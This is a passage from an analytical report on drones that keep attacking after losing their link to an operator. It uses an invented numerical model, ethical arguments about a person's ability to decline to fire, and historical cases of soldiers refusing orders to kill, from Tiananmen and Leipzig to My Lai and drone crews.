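Unlike fallback autonomy, the nuclear systems are meant mainly to deter. Gower says that the British letter deters an enemy whatever the prime minister has written, because the enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the Dead Hand secret, since a system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Fallback autonomy might discourage an enemy from jamming, but armies buy it mainly to hit targets. According to War on the Rocks, the United States wants it to prepare for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific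 without reliable communications. The nuclear cases therefore show how governments have hedged against misleading silence, but they offer little guide to how often an army would let a drone strike without a link.

### How many refusals a lost link overrides

A simple model can separate refusals that an army overrides by accident from those that someone overrides on purpose. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

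Suppose the link fails on 30% of missions (*j* = 0.3), operators would refuse 20% of ordered strikes (*r* = 0.2), and the two are independent. Out of 100 ordered strikes, the link holds for 70, and operators refuse 14 of those. It fails for the other 30, of which operators would have refused 6.

A weapon that requires a live link strikes only when the link holds and the operator is willing, so it carries out 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of ordered strikes. With fallback autonomy, it carries out all of them except the 14% where the operator's refusal gets through, which makes 86%. The army gains 30 strikes per 100 ordered, and the operator wanted 24 of them. The operator would have refused the rest, which make up only *j* × *r* = 6% of all ordered strikes.

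Suppose a commander can cut the link whenever an operator is about to refuse. This deliberate cut-off brings the total to 100 strikes, including all 20 that operators would have refused. The next table repeats the calculation for a radio that fails on only 2% of missions.

| Share of ordered strikes | *j* = 0.3 | *j* = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happen if the weapon requires a link | 56% | 78.4% |
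| Happen with fallback autonomy | 86% | 80.4% |
| Bypass a refusal through accidental loss | 6% | 0.4% |
| Bypass a refusal through deliberate cut-off | 20% | 20% |

The share of strikes that bypass a refusal equals *r* multiplied by the chance that the link is down when the operator would refuse. If links fail at random, that chance is *j*, which a better radio brings close to zero. If somebody cuts the link in response to a refusal, the chance is 1, however reliable the radio is.

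The model's most doubtful assumption is that lost links and refusals are independent, because real links do not fail at random. Jamming may be heaviest around bunkers and artillery, where operators have little reason to refuse, and the accidental figure would then fall below 6%. It would rise if operators had more doubts about targets in heavily jammed towns. With the same *j* and *r*, the overlap between lost links and refusals could be anything from zero to 20%. At 20%, accidental failures would bypass as many refusals as deliberate cut-off does.

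The model also treats the link as either working or dead when the operator decides. But someone who objects to the whole mission may stop it long before the jamming starts, which makes 6% too high. The model leaves out misses and second attempts, and it uses the same refusal rate whatever the weapon does. An operator who knows that a drone may become impossible to recall might refuse to launch it, and losing the link can't override that refusal.

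No one knows the true value of *r* either. If operators would refuse only 1% of strikes, accidental link loss at *j* = 0.3 would bypass their refusal in 0.3% of all strikes, and deliberately cutting the link could bypass it in at most 1%.

### Who can make the link fail

Accidental link losses still matter on a badly jammed front. In the model, if 70% of links failed, accidents alone would bypass the operator's refusal in 14% of ordered strikes. But random failures affect willing and unwilling operators alike, so many of the strikes they let through are ones the operator wanted. The greater danger to refusal comes from a person who can cut a link, or declare it lost, after learning that an operator is unwilling.

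Cutting a link takes no special technology. A commander could switch off a transmitter or cancel an operator's network access. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones in the unconfirmed test near Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their own communications link, though the account gives no sign that an operator was unwilling. Armies also have legitimate reasons for radio silence, since a transmission can give away a position. Gower notes that a British missile submarine stays silent on patrol for much the same reason, and would transmit only if it could no longer do its main job.

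If one operator refuses to strike, a commander might find it easier to give the controls to a willing operator nearby than to cut the link deliberately. This is a serious objection to the idea that cutting the link would be much use in that situation. It becomes more useful when a whole crew refuses or when there are only seconds left. It could also affect many weapons at once and let the commander blame the enemy's jamming.

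A drone's software can also declare a link lost without anyone touching the radio. It does so after a set period without heartbeats, and the person who chooses that period may never have met the operator or seen the target. If the period is thirty seconds, the operator can still call off the attack after a brief interruption, but if it is half a second, an ordinary flicker in the signal could leave the software in control of the strike unless the designers have provided some safeguard.

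## Why it might matter that a person can decline to fire

The argument's third premise is that the ability to decline a strike is worth keeping. Whether it is depends on what the operator would be declining. Suppose the operator in the imaginary flight looks at the truck again at minute 20 and sees people beside it. They might be prisoners with their hands tied, whom the commander wants dead, or they might be enemy soldiers on a break, one of them washing his hair in a tin tub.

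Killing the prisoners would be a war crime, and the operator has a duty to refuse. Killing the man in the tub would be lawful, because the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers at almost any time, armed or unarmed, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been too badly wounded to fight. (Human-rights law gives police no such general permission.) The law allows the operator to spare the bather but does not require it.

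These cases need different defences. The law forbids killing the prisoners, so a machine that reliably followed the law would spare them just as an operator who refused would. But the law doesn't require anyone to spare the bather, so even a machine that followed it perfectly might kill him.

### Sparing a lawful target

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several cases like the bather's in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. In each, a soldier has an enemy in his sights but does not want to shoot because the enemy is doing something such as bathing or smoking a cigarette. The best known comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of an enemy trench and ran along the top, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he held his fire because this man was "visibly a fellow-creature,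 similar to yourself". He admitted that he also held back because he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards.

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus based an argument against autonomous weapons on a person's ability to decline to fire. Leveringhaus restates the argument in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), defining human agency in war as refusing to carry out an order. A robot may pick one enemy soldier out of three, but it will then carry out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision to kill.

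In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky turn a person's ability to decline to fire into an argument about the law itself. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and they still object to the weapons.

Shany and Shereshevsky start from the point that the law permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to. It treats killing as a compromise with a bad situation and leaves armies free to kill less than it allows. People often hold back, out of pity, principle or whim. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, had such moments in mind when he wrote of things that are "lawful, but it's awful". A machine instructed to attack a certain kind of target will attack every one it can. If armies handed their targeting to such machines,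 the most violence the law allows could become the norm. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that something would be lost even if the machines committed fewer crimes.

They object to losing the choice itself, rather than the kindness a soldier might show. Soldiers can be vengeful as well as merciful, so an argument based on their compassion would also have to account for their cruelty. As long as a person can still hold fire, for a good reason or for none, the outcome isn't settled in advance and the man in the tub has some chance of living.

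The argument's weakest step is the one about machines. A machine uses all the force its settings allow, which need not be all the force the law allows. A commander could set it not to attack anyone outside a vehicle, which would spare the bather. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case, although someone would have to program that restraint in advance too. They see few signs that any state plans to build such a weapon.

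An army can also forbid its soldiers to show mercy that the law permits. No international court would punish an operator for sparing the bather, but the operator's own commander might. Orwell does not mention an order to shoot the running man, so he may not have disobeyed anyone by holding his fire. His story is good evidence that people show mercy when the choice is theirs, but weaker evidence of what they do when a superior is telling them to fire.

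Both arguments allow exceptions. Suppose that replacing human crews with autonomous weapons would kill 20 soldiers whom somebody would otherwise have spared, but save 200 civilians whom tired crews would have hit by mistake. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify the replacement, and so do Shany and Shereshevsky. They say only that the loss of human choice calls for a stronger justification, and that whoever wants the weapons must provide it.

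### What a lost link takes away

Shany and Shereshevsky write about weapons with no person involved in the final targeting decision. That description fits a drone that searches for a new target after losing contact. It fits less well when a drone finishes an attack on a truck that its operator has looked at and chosen, because the operator had the chance to spare the truck.

Even so, Walzer's cases suggest why the last part of a flight might matter. Each soldier hesitated because he saw something, such as a man's falling trousers, that nobody could have known about when planning the attack. An operator who objects to a war, or to an obviously criminal order, can usually say so before launch. But mercy like Orwell's tends to come late, when the operator can see the target most clearly and jamming is most likely to have cut the link.

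Shany and Shereshevsky require only that the operator be formally able to choose, even if the operator is under pressure or inclined to trust whatever a computer recommends. This protects their argument from the objection that busy operators rarely stop to think, but it also means they are defending a rather minimal form of choice. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has asked whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander might in principle show mercy, if the victims' hope of it is futile anyway. A soldier targeted by an operator who approves ten strikes a minute is in much the same position as those victims.

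### How real soldiers behave

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of these weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the result. He reviews decades of psychological research on real soldiers.

In a study of experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs, the stress of simulated combat impaired their thinking more than being drunk would have. In another experiment, anxious police officers wrongly shot surrendering suspects almost 20% of the time, nearly twice as often as calmer officers did. American soldiers who were angry were more likely to hit and kick civilians. In 2015, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of people. They had taken the shape of its arches as a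 sign that it was a Taliban base, although such arches are common in the region. The study most relevant to refusal found that 59% of Norwegian cadets who had barely slept were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.

Heller also thinks compassion makes a difference less often than its admirers suppose. It cannot prevent accidents, and by one estimate Heller cites, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. And little modern killing happens face to face. Heller writes that people look like little more than smudges on a screen to someone flying a drone from another continent.

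Sparing an enemy can also harm people. In one of Walzer's cases, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War saw a German wander into view, enjoying the spring weather. They argued about whether to shoot him and decided to scare him off instead. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant, arguing that the German might have gone on to kill prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often spared enemies like this would lose the war, which would be a disaster if it were defending its country against an invader.

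All this weakens any case for human control that rests on human virtue. But most of Heller's evidence concerns people who fired when they should not have, and fallback autonomy raises the narrower question of whether a person should be able to stop a drone that already has a target. A frightened or prejudiced operator whose only power is to send a stop command cannot use it to kill anybody. The likely mistake is to spare someone who should have been hit, so the Anzio sergeant's complaint matters more here than the experiments do. An operator who can also steer is more dangerous, because the controls that turn a drone away from a child could also turn it toward one.

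Some opponents of autonomous weapons reject the comparison with real soldiers altogether. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) points out that a soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by saying that other soldiers kill three, because the standard is perfection when innocent lives are at stake. That seems right as an answer to the soldier, but it is less help to a government that must choose between two imperfect ways of attacking the same target. The government would need a very good reason to choose the one that kills more civilians.

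In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon, wants a person to keep the decision to fire in close ground combat, even though he once got that decision wrong. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, he authorised his men to fire after his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio traffic all indicated the same location. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos does not believe that software can tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb, but he thinks software that could flag contradictions in his information might have helped him that day. Because the mistake was his own, his story is better evidence that human judgment can fail than that relying on it is the remedy, but it supports having a person and a machine check each other.

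### Whether cruelty comes from emotions or from systems

James Dawes (2022) offers another reply in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for the British campaign group Article 36. He argues that it is a mistake to blame atrocities on soldiers' rage, fear or sadism, and so to expect machines without emotions to prevent them. Researchers who studied the perpetrators of the Holocaust looked for traits that set them apart and found that millions of harmless people shared those traits. The difference was mainly the system around the perpetrators, which taught them to see their victims as inferior and led them into violence by small steps.

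Such systems also produce software. Dawes gives the example of an Amazon hiring program that marked down women without malfunctioning, because it had learned the bias in its data. An army that regards every man in a certain district as an enemy can build that belief into a weapon's targeting rules, and the weapon will apply it without anger or exception. Dawes adds that distance makes violence easier. A person close to a victim notices whether the victim looks young or frightened, whereas someone programming an autonomous weapon has only a hypothetical target in mind.

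This is a good answer to the claim that machines would end war crimes, but it gives little reason to expect much of operators. If an army's training and propaganda can lead ordinary people to commit atrocities, they can also lead an ordinary operator to watch one on a screen without pressing the stop button. Dawes also agrees with Heller that most civilian harm in war does not come from deliberate atrocities. He attributes most of it to mistakes and to the steady accumulation of "collateral damage" that armies have learned to regard as normal. Operators who have also learned to regard such harm as normal may see no reason to refuse an attack that causes it.

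### Whether anyone was deliberating in the first place

Kyle Bogosian, who served in a US field artillery unit, objects that philosophers have an unrealistic picture of how soldiers kill. He writes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that soldiers learn to fight as a mechanical procedure and memorise rules of engagement that work much like an algorithm. Infantry often fire at a position to keep the enemy's heads down, without aiming at anyone in particular. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a separate centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew that may never see the target loads and shoots. Nobody stops to consider whether the killing is right. If people kill this way, he argues, little is lost when a machine does it instead.

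Heller adds that about 90% of soldiers in the Vietnam War reportedly fired at the enemy. On this view, mercy is too rare to be a strong argument against a more accurate weapon.

Bogosian's account of artillery is convincing, but drones have changed some of what it describes. The pilot of a first-person-view drone chases one man and watches him until the screen goes blank. The Past's *War Classics*, a magazine review of Walzer's book, raises the question of how operators in Ukraine feel when they see a soldier's last moment of terror. Those operators are far away, yet they may see more of the person they are killing than Orwell could at a hundred yards. Heller's description of smudges on a screen fits some drone warfare, but it fits this kind poorly. Still, an operator who sees a face may not hesitate, especially after doing this two hundred times.

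Heller and Horowitz also object that a person has already made the choice. Heller includes the people who wrote the weapon's targeting rules as well as whoever launched it. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* likewise describes the robots as carrying out their programmers' decisions. Sparrow argues that a killing with no human intention behind it disrespects the victim, but he admits that this argument is much weaker if the robot is just a tool that someone is using.

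Heller points out that navies have accepted such weapons for decades. Since the early 1960s, helicopters have dropped the Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact, and the torpedo then searches for any submarine within range. Heller even sees an advantage in deciding early. People who program or launch a weapon are usually rested, out of danger and able to take their time, so their decisions should be better than those of an operator who has three seconds to decide.

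Leveringhaus replies that a decision someone can still revise differs from one that nobody can, and accepts that many ordinary weapons are therefore more troubling than people assume. His position is consistent, but few militaries will give up torpedoes because of it. Heller's point about calm programmers is strong with regard to accuracy. But a programmer who decides in March that a drone may attack trucks cannot know who will be standing beside one in June. Calm deliberation also offers no protection if the people deliberating want the wrong thing.

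### A check on whoever gives the orders

Operators who can refuse can also restrain their commander, even if they are no wiser or kinder than machines. A commander who wants the prisoners by the truck dead needs other people to kill them. Each of those people might refuse, and a commander who expects that may never give the order. Requiring a second signature on a cheque offers similar protection, because the second signatory may not want what the first one wants.

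One commenter on Bogosian's post imagines a leader who loses an election and refuses to leave office. The commenter expects that human soldiers would "balk at defending the would-be dictator", whereas a robot army would obey. Bogosian answers that machines able to take over all the work of soldiers would need something like general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. That may be true of a robot army, and designers might build some machines to refuse unlawful orders. But Bogosian's answer doesn't apply to a Bumblebee, which can strike a building without general intelligence or any understanding of elections.

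Several of the objections are weaker against the political argument than against the moral one. Bogosian's artillery strike involves an observer, a fire direction centre and a gun crew. This long chain spreads responsibility thinly, which is discouraging if we want somebody to weigh the morality of the killing. But it also makes it harder for one person to misuse the guns, because everyone in the chain has to go along. And if Heller is right that the real decision belongs to whoever programs and launches the weapon, then fewer people are deciding, and a ruler can more easily make sure that all of them are loyal.

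Human bias somewhat weakens the political argument, though less than it weakens claims about human virtue. Operators who share their commander's hatreds will not restrain the commander. Others may refuse for bad reasons. For example, a crew that sympathised with a coup could decline to defend an elected government. The power to refuse is worth having only if the people who give orders are more likely to misuse weapons than operators are to misuse that power, and that will vary by country.

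The timing of a refusal also matters. Under fallback autonomy the operator can still refuse to launch, so the late part of the flight matters mainly when the commander has lied. An operator told that the truck is carrying ammunition might launch without objection, then see the bound prisoners at minute 35. The video is the operator's own evidence of what the order really means, but with the link cut at minute 25, it comes too late to act on.

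The political argument fails if operators practically never refuse. If a commander needs ten crews to carry out a massacre, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 89%. If each has a 1% chance, it falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real crews are not independent, since they share their training and their fear of punishment. One refusal may encourage others, or may just get that crew replaced. A single refusal could matter if it delayed the killing or brought it to light, but a commander whose crews each had a 1% chance of refusing would have little reason to worry.

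Heller believes that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians armed groups deliberately kill each year. That may well be right, but counting deaths misses the orders that soldiers refused, which the intended victims may never have known about, and the orders that commanders were afraid to give. Better evidence would come from cases in which people ordered to kill understood what they were about to do and had reason to fear punishment, and in which it is possible to tell whether their refusal saved anybody.

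## When people ordered to kill have refused

In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, although he understood his orders and had good reason to expect punishment. He commanded the 38th Group Army, a powerful force based near the capital, where students calling for democratic reform had occupied Tiananmen Square. According to the transcript of his court-martial, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), his superiors told him on 18 May to have 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles in the city within two days. Xu, who had come from hospital after passing a kidney stone the evening before, asked what the "other weapons" in the plan were and learned that they included heavy machine guns. He replied that a mass political movement needed a political solution, that good and bad people were mixed together in Beijing,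 and that carrying out such a task might make someone a "sinner of history".

But Xu telephoned his army's political commissar to pass on the order, leaving others to decide who would command. He told the court he thought the unit should obey, even though he would not take part himself. The 38th went into Beijing without him, and as far as anyone can tell, his refusal saved nobody. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people on 3 and 4 June, and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu was sentenced to five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*. The prosecutor accused him of seriously interfering with the deployment, but the evidence of harm read out in court was foreign news reports and leaflets calling him a hero.

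### Leipzig and Moscow

Four months after the killings in Beijing, East Germans feared the same in Leipzig. The police plan for Monday 9 October 1989 forbade any gathering in the city centre and assigned about 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and factory militiamen to enforce the ban. If a march formed anyway, they were to split it, surround the pieces and arrest the ringleaders, according to the historian Hertle in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. The authorities had openly threatened to use weapons. By half past six that evening, more than 70,000 people were marching.

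At 6.35 the police chief got the interior minister's approval to protect his own forces instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local Communist Party, then told the security forces to do nothing unless someone attacked them. He had phoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

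Who made the decision is disputed. According to *October 9, 1989*, by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig, the party leader Erich Honecker could not be reached by telephone, so Hackenberg revoked the order on his own authority. That would mean a local official overrode a plan from Berlin. Krenz's supporters credited Krenz, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that December. If Hertle is right about the minister's approval, the police chief disobeyed nobody. Neither Hertle nor the museum describes a policeman refusing an order to fire.

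Men lower down refused more quietly. Only one battalion of the factory militia turned up at full strength. Five other units had between 40% and 58% of their men, and half of the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides. Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act, so it is hard to say how much the missing men mattered. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin had rehearsed the dispersal the day before. They followed events over a live television link, without sound, and the pictures shocked them. This is some evidence that a live view can change the mind of a person far from the scene, though they saw a crowd too big to disperse, which is a practical reason for holding back as well as a moral one.

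In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, surrounded by a large crowd. The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991 Grozny in 1995* describes a plan of attack in which paratroopers would open corridors through the crowd and storm the entrances, and a KGB special unit called Alpha would then clear the building room by room. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but the assault never came.

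The usual explanation is that soldiers refused. The Moscow Times (2019) says the attack stopped largely because too many commanders would not follow orders. An eyewitness account from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) says Alpha refused to fire on the people.

Brusstar and Jones (1995), in *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, find much less open disobedience. Nearly all the top commanders obeyed the plotters at first, and the tanks entered Moscow on schedule. At the meeting that planned the assault, nobody refused his task. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, thought it a "dubious idea" but did not say so. He and the head of the air force then privately promised Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack. They never had to, because the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, called off the assault after hearing how large the crowd was. Only a few troops had gone over to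 Yeltsin.

This account is more convincing for the army, because after the coup failed, officers had good reason to remember themselves as heroes, and Brusstar and Jones note that some did. It does not rule out a refusal by Alpha, which belonged to the KGB. The prospect of disobedience is also still important in this account. Commanders were willing to move their troops into the city but balked at using them against the crowd, and Brusstar and Jones think this reluctance doomed the coup.

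### How often armies refuse

It is uncertain whether the head of Tunisia's army, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire on protesters during the 2011 uprising. In a popular story, he rejected such an order from President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, but later accounts question whether Ben Ali ever gave it. The police had already shot many protesters by the time of the supposed refusal. Soldiers did climb out of their armoured vehicles to pose for photographs with demonstrators, and Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia. Even if there was no order for Ammar to refuse, the army's obvious sympathies may have helped persuade Ben Ali to leave.

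Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) give a better idea of how common refusal is than a handful of famous cases can. For *Mass Protests and the Military*, they looked for every case between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement tried to remove an authoritarian ruler, the police failed to contain it, and the ruler needed the army. They found 40. The army used large-scale violence in 19 of these. In 15 it shifted its loyalty, by staying in barracks or openly siding with the protesters, and in the other 6 it staged a coup. Armies therefore abandoned the ruler in 21 cases, slightly more often than they defended him.

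Rulers also fell more often when the army refused. The ruler was gone within a year after 13 of the 15 loyalty shifts, compared with 12 of the 19 crackdowns. Five years later, 12 of the countries where the army shifted its loyalty were democracies, compared with 5 of those where it cracked down. Some armies may have deserted rulers who were already about to fall, which would produce the same pattern.

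Croissant and colleagues treat the choice as one that military leaders make for the whole institution, separate from desertion by individual soldiers. In Syria, elite units obeyed President Bashar al-Assad's order to attack protesters in 2011, and many soldiers deserted only afterwards. In Beijing, there were scattered reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit changed sides. Objections by individual soldiers did not stop either army. But the figures don't show why generals held back, and one possible reason is that they doubted their soldiers would obey.

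The best-known numbers on defection come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted a defection only when security forces systematically failed to carry out orders on a large scale, so one soldier refusing to fire would not qualify. In the study's statistical model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections made success 46 times more likely.

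That figure multiplies the odds of success against failure, not the probability. Suppose a campaign without defections has one chance of success for every four of failure, or 20%. Multiplying the odds by 46 gives 46 to 4, or 92%. (This ignores partial successes, which the model treats separately.) The effect is still huge, but an estimate from 94 campaigns is bound to be rough. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them.

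A more serious problem is that Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections at any point in a campaign, including its last days, when soldiers might have been joining a side that had already won. They say their design cannot establish causality. They also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested the book that Chenoweth and Stephan later built on this work. He found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, be enough to overturn its main result, the advantage of nonviolence over violence. Such campaigns are easy to miss, since a protest that soldiers crush on its first day may never be recorded. His criticism concerns the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns, but it also affects the evidence on defections. If the missing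 campaigns failed because soldiers obeyed, adding them would strengthen the link between defection and success. It would also show that soldiers refuse less often than the data suggest, weakening the argument's fourth premise, that people refuse often enough to matter.

Another reason for caution about the older success rates is that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, according to Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns*.

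The form disobedience takes may matter as much as how often it happens. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) separated several kinds of disloyalty that earlier studies had grouped together. Nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, to criticise the government or to withdraw their support from it. Desertion and switching sides were more common in violent campaigns. Some of Leipzig's militiamen shirked by staying at home. Fallback autonomy undermines this kind of refusal the most, because a weapon that carries on without a signal does not need a reluctant operator to do anything more.

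### Arkhipov and Petrov

The two most celebrated refusals of the nuclear age were not refusals of an order from above. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. By the best-known account, its exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

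Historians disagree about how close the crew came to firing. The most dramatic version depends on the memory of one officer, Vadim Orlov, and others who took part in the mission questioned it. It is also unclear whether Arkhipov's consent was formally required or whether he simply calmed a colleague. But if the story is even roughly true, Moscow could not have stopped the submarine, and the decision not to fire came from someone on board. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link would have no one on board to make that decision and would only follow its settings.

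Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when satellites wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Whether he prevented a war depends on what they would have done with a different report. Podvig describes a Soviet system in which no launch was possible until the leadership issued a preliminary command, so a mistake by Petrov alone would probably not have caused a launch. Because Petrov had neither missiles nor an order to launch them, his case is weak evidence that people disobey orders to kill, though it is good evidence for keeping a person involved who can doubt a machine.

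### The person about to fire

Some soldiers have refused to kill at the last moment. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 Vietnamese villagers. Several members of the company refused to shoot, but others beside them kept shooting. The killing slowed when Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had seen the bodies from the air, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. His radio report helped bring about a ceasefire. Like a drone operator, Thompson had a view from above and a radio, but he could also put his helicopter in the soldiers' way. Even so, he acted too late to save most of the victims.

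Experiments suggest how such a person's surroundings affect the chance of refusal. In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks for wrong answers. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram repeated the experiment under different conditions, usually with 40 new volunteers each time, and reported in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) how many continued to the highest shock.

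| Arrangement | Continued to the highest shock |
| --- | --- |
| Victim in another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 65% |
| Victim in another room, with audible protests | 62.5% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer did another task | 92.5% |
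| Two other apparent volunteers refused first | 10% |

In Milgram's experiments, people were more likely to refuse when they were near the victim or far from the person giving orders. A drone operator may be far from both, or a commander watching the same video may instead be standing right behind the operator. The operator may see a man's face on camera but can't hear him. Milgram's results therefore suggest that the commander's location matters, but they don't predict whether a drone crew would be more or less obedient than a rifle squad.

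When the experimenter instructed volunteers by telephone, some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and let him think they were complying. This was also shirking, and a weapon that needs continual help from its operator gives the operator more chances to do it.

Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale have well-known weaknesses. Many volunteers later said they had doubted that the shocks were real. Soldiers, unlike the volunteers, are trained to obey and may face prison if they refuse. The differences in obedience between versions of the experiment are probably more informative than the percentage who obeyed in any one version.

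Surveys can ask soldiers how they would respond to hypothetical orders. In 2025 Charli Carpenter's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty American service members, and UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) reports that just over 40% gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey. The most common example was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned. Respondents gave their examples unprompted, so the other 74% did not necessarily mean that they would harm civilians. But recognising a duty is easier than acting on it, and in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter says that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

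An older survey of troops at war was less encouraging. In 2006 a US Army mental health team asked soldiers and Marines in Iraq whether they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said yes. Reporting a friend is different from refusing an order, and may be harder. Still, the 80% in Carpenter's poll may not all refuse when the time comes. After hardly sleeping, most of the Norwegian cadets in Heller's review were willing to shoot at people they could not identify.

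### What is known about drone crews

There is very little public record of drone operators refusing to strike. Crews do call off attacks when a child or an unexpected car appears, and armed forces sometimes release the video. But an operator who aborts because the rules require it is usually obeying, and because armies choose which footage to publish, it doesn't show how often crews abort. There seems to be no published count of strikes that operators stopped against a commander's wishes.

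Most of the dissent that has become public came after people had carried out their orders. Brandon Bryant, who had operated cameras on American drones, became a critic of the programme after leaving the Air Force. In 2015 he and three other veterans, who had all taken part in the programme for years, wrote an open letter to President Barack Obama condemning drone strikes.

Studies of psychological strain among drone operators do not measure how often they refuse to strike. In 2013, a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjustment for differences between the groups. In 2014, the military psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These findings count against the idea that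 killing through a screen is like playing a video game. But a person can be distressed by a strike and still carry it out, and the distress might even be a sign that they did not refuse.

In one unusually well-documented failure, an American drone crew in Nevada spent more than three hours in February 2010 watching a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Analysts in Florida following the same video reported seeing children. The crew, who were looking for reasons to go ahead with a strike, played this down, and helicopters attacked the vehicles, killing as many as 23 civilians. Military investigators later blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting, among other failures. Nobody stopped the attack, even though the live link worked, there was plenty of time and many people were watching.

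None of this shows that drone operators never refuse. The only sign of a successful refusal may be a drone that returned with its weapons, and a tactful commander might record it as a technical fault. In the invented model of lost links, operators would refuse 20% of strikes, but there is no good evidence for that figure or for one as low as 1%.

### Who can refuse before launch

Many people have to cooperate before an operator has anything to watch. In the imaginary attack on the truck, they might include the following.

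| Person | Task | What they probably know | What a refusal could stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commander | Orders the mission | Its purpose, and often the target | The mission, unless a superior finds someone else |
| Planner or analyst | Chooses the area and assesses the target | The evidence that the target is military | One mission, or a series of them |
| Technician or programmer | Maintains drones and sets their lost-link behaviour | What the weapon can do, but rarely whom it will hit | Many drones at once |
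| Loader or launch crew | Fits the warhead and launches the drone | Perhaps only where it is going | One drone |
| Operator before launch | Accepts the mission | The briefing | One drone, or several |

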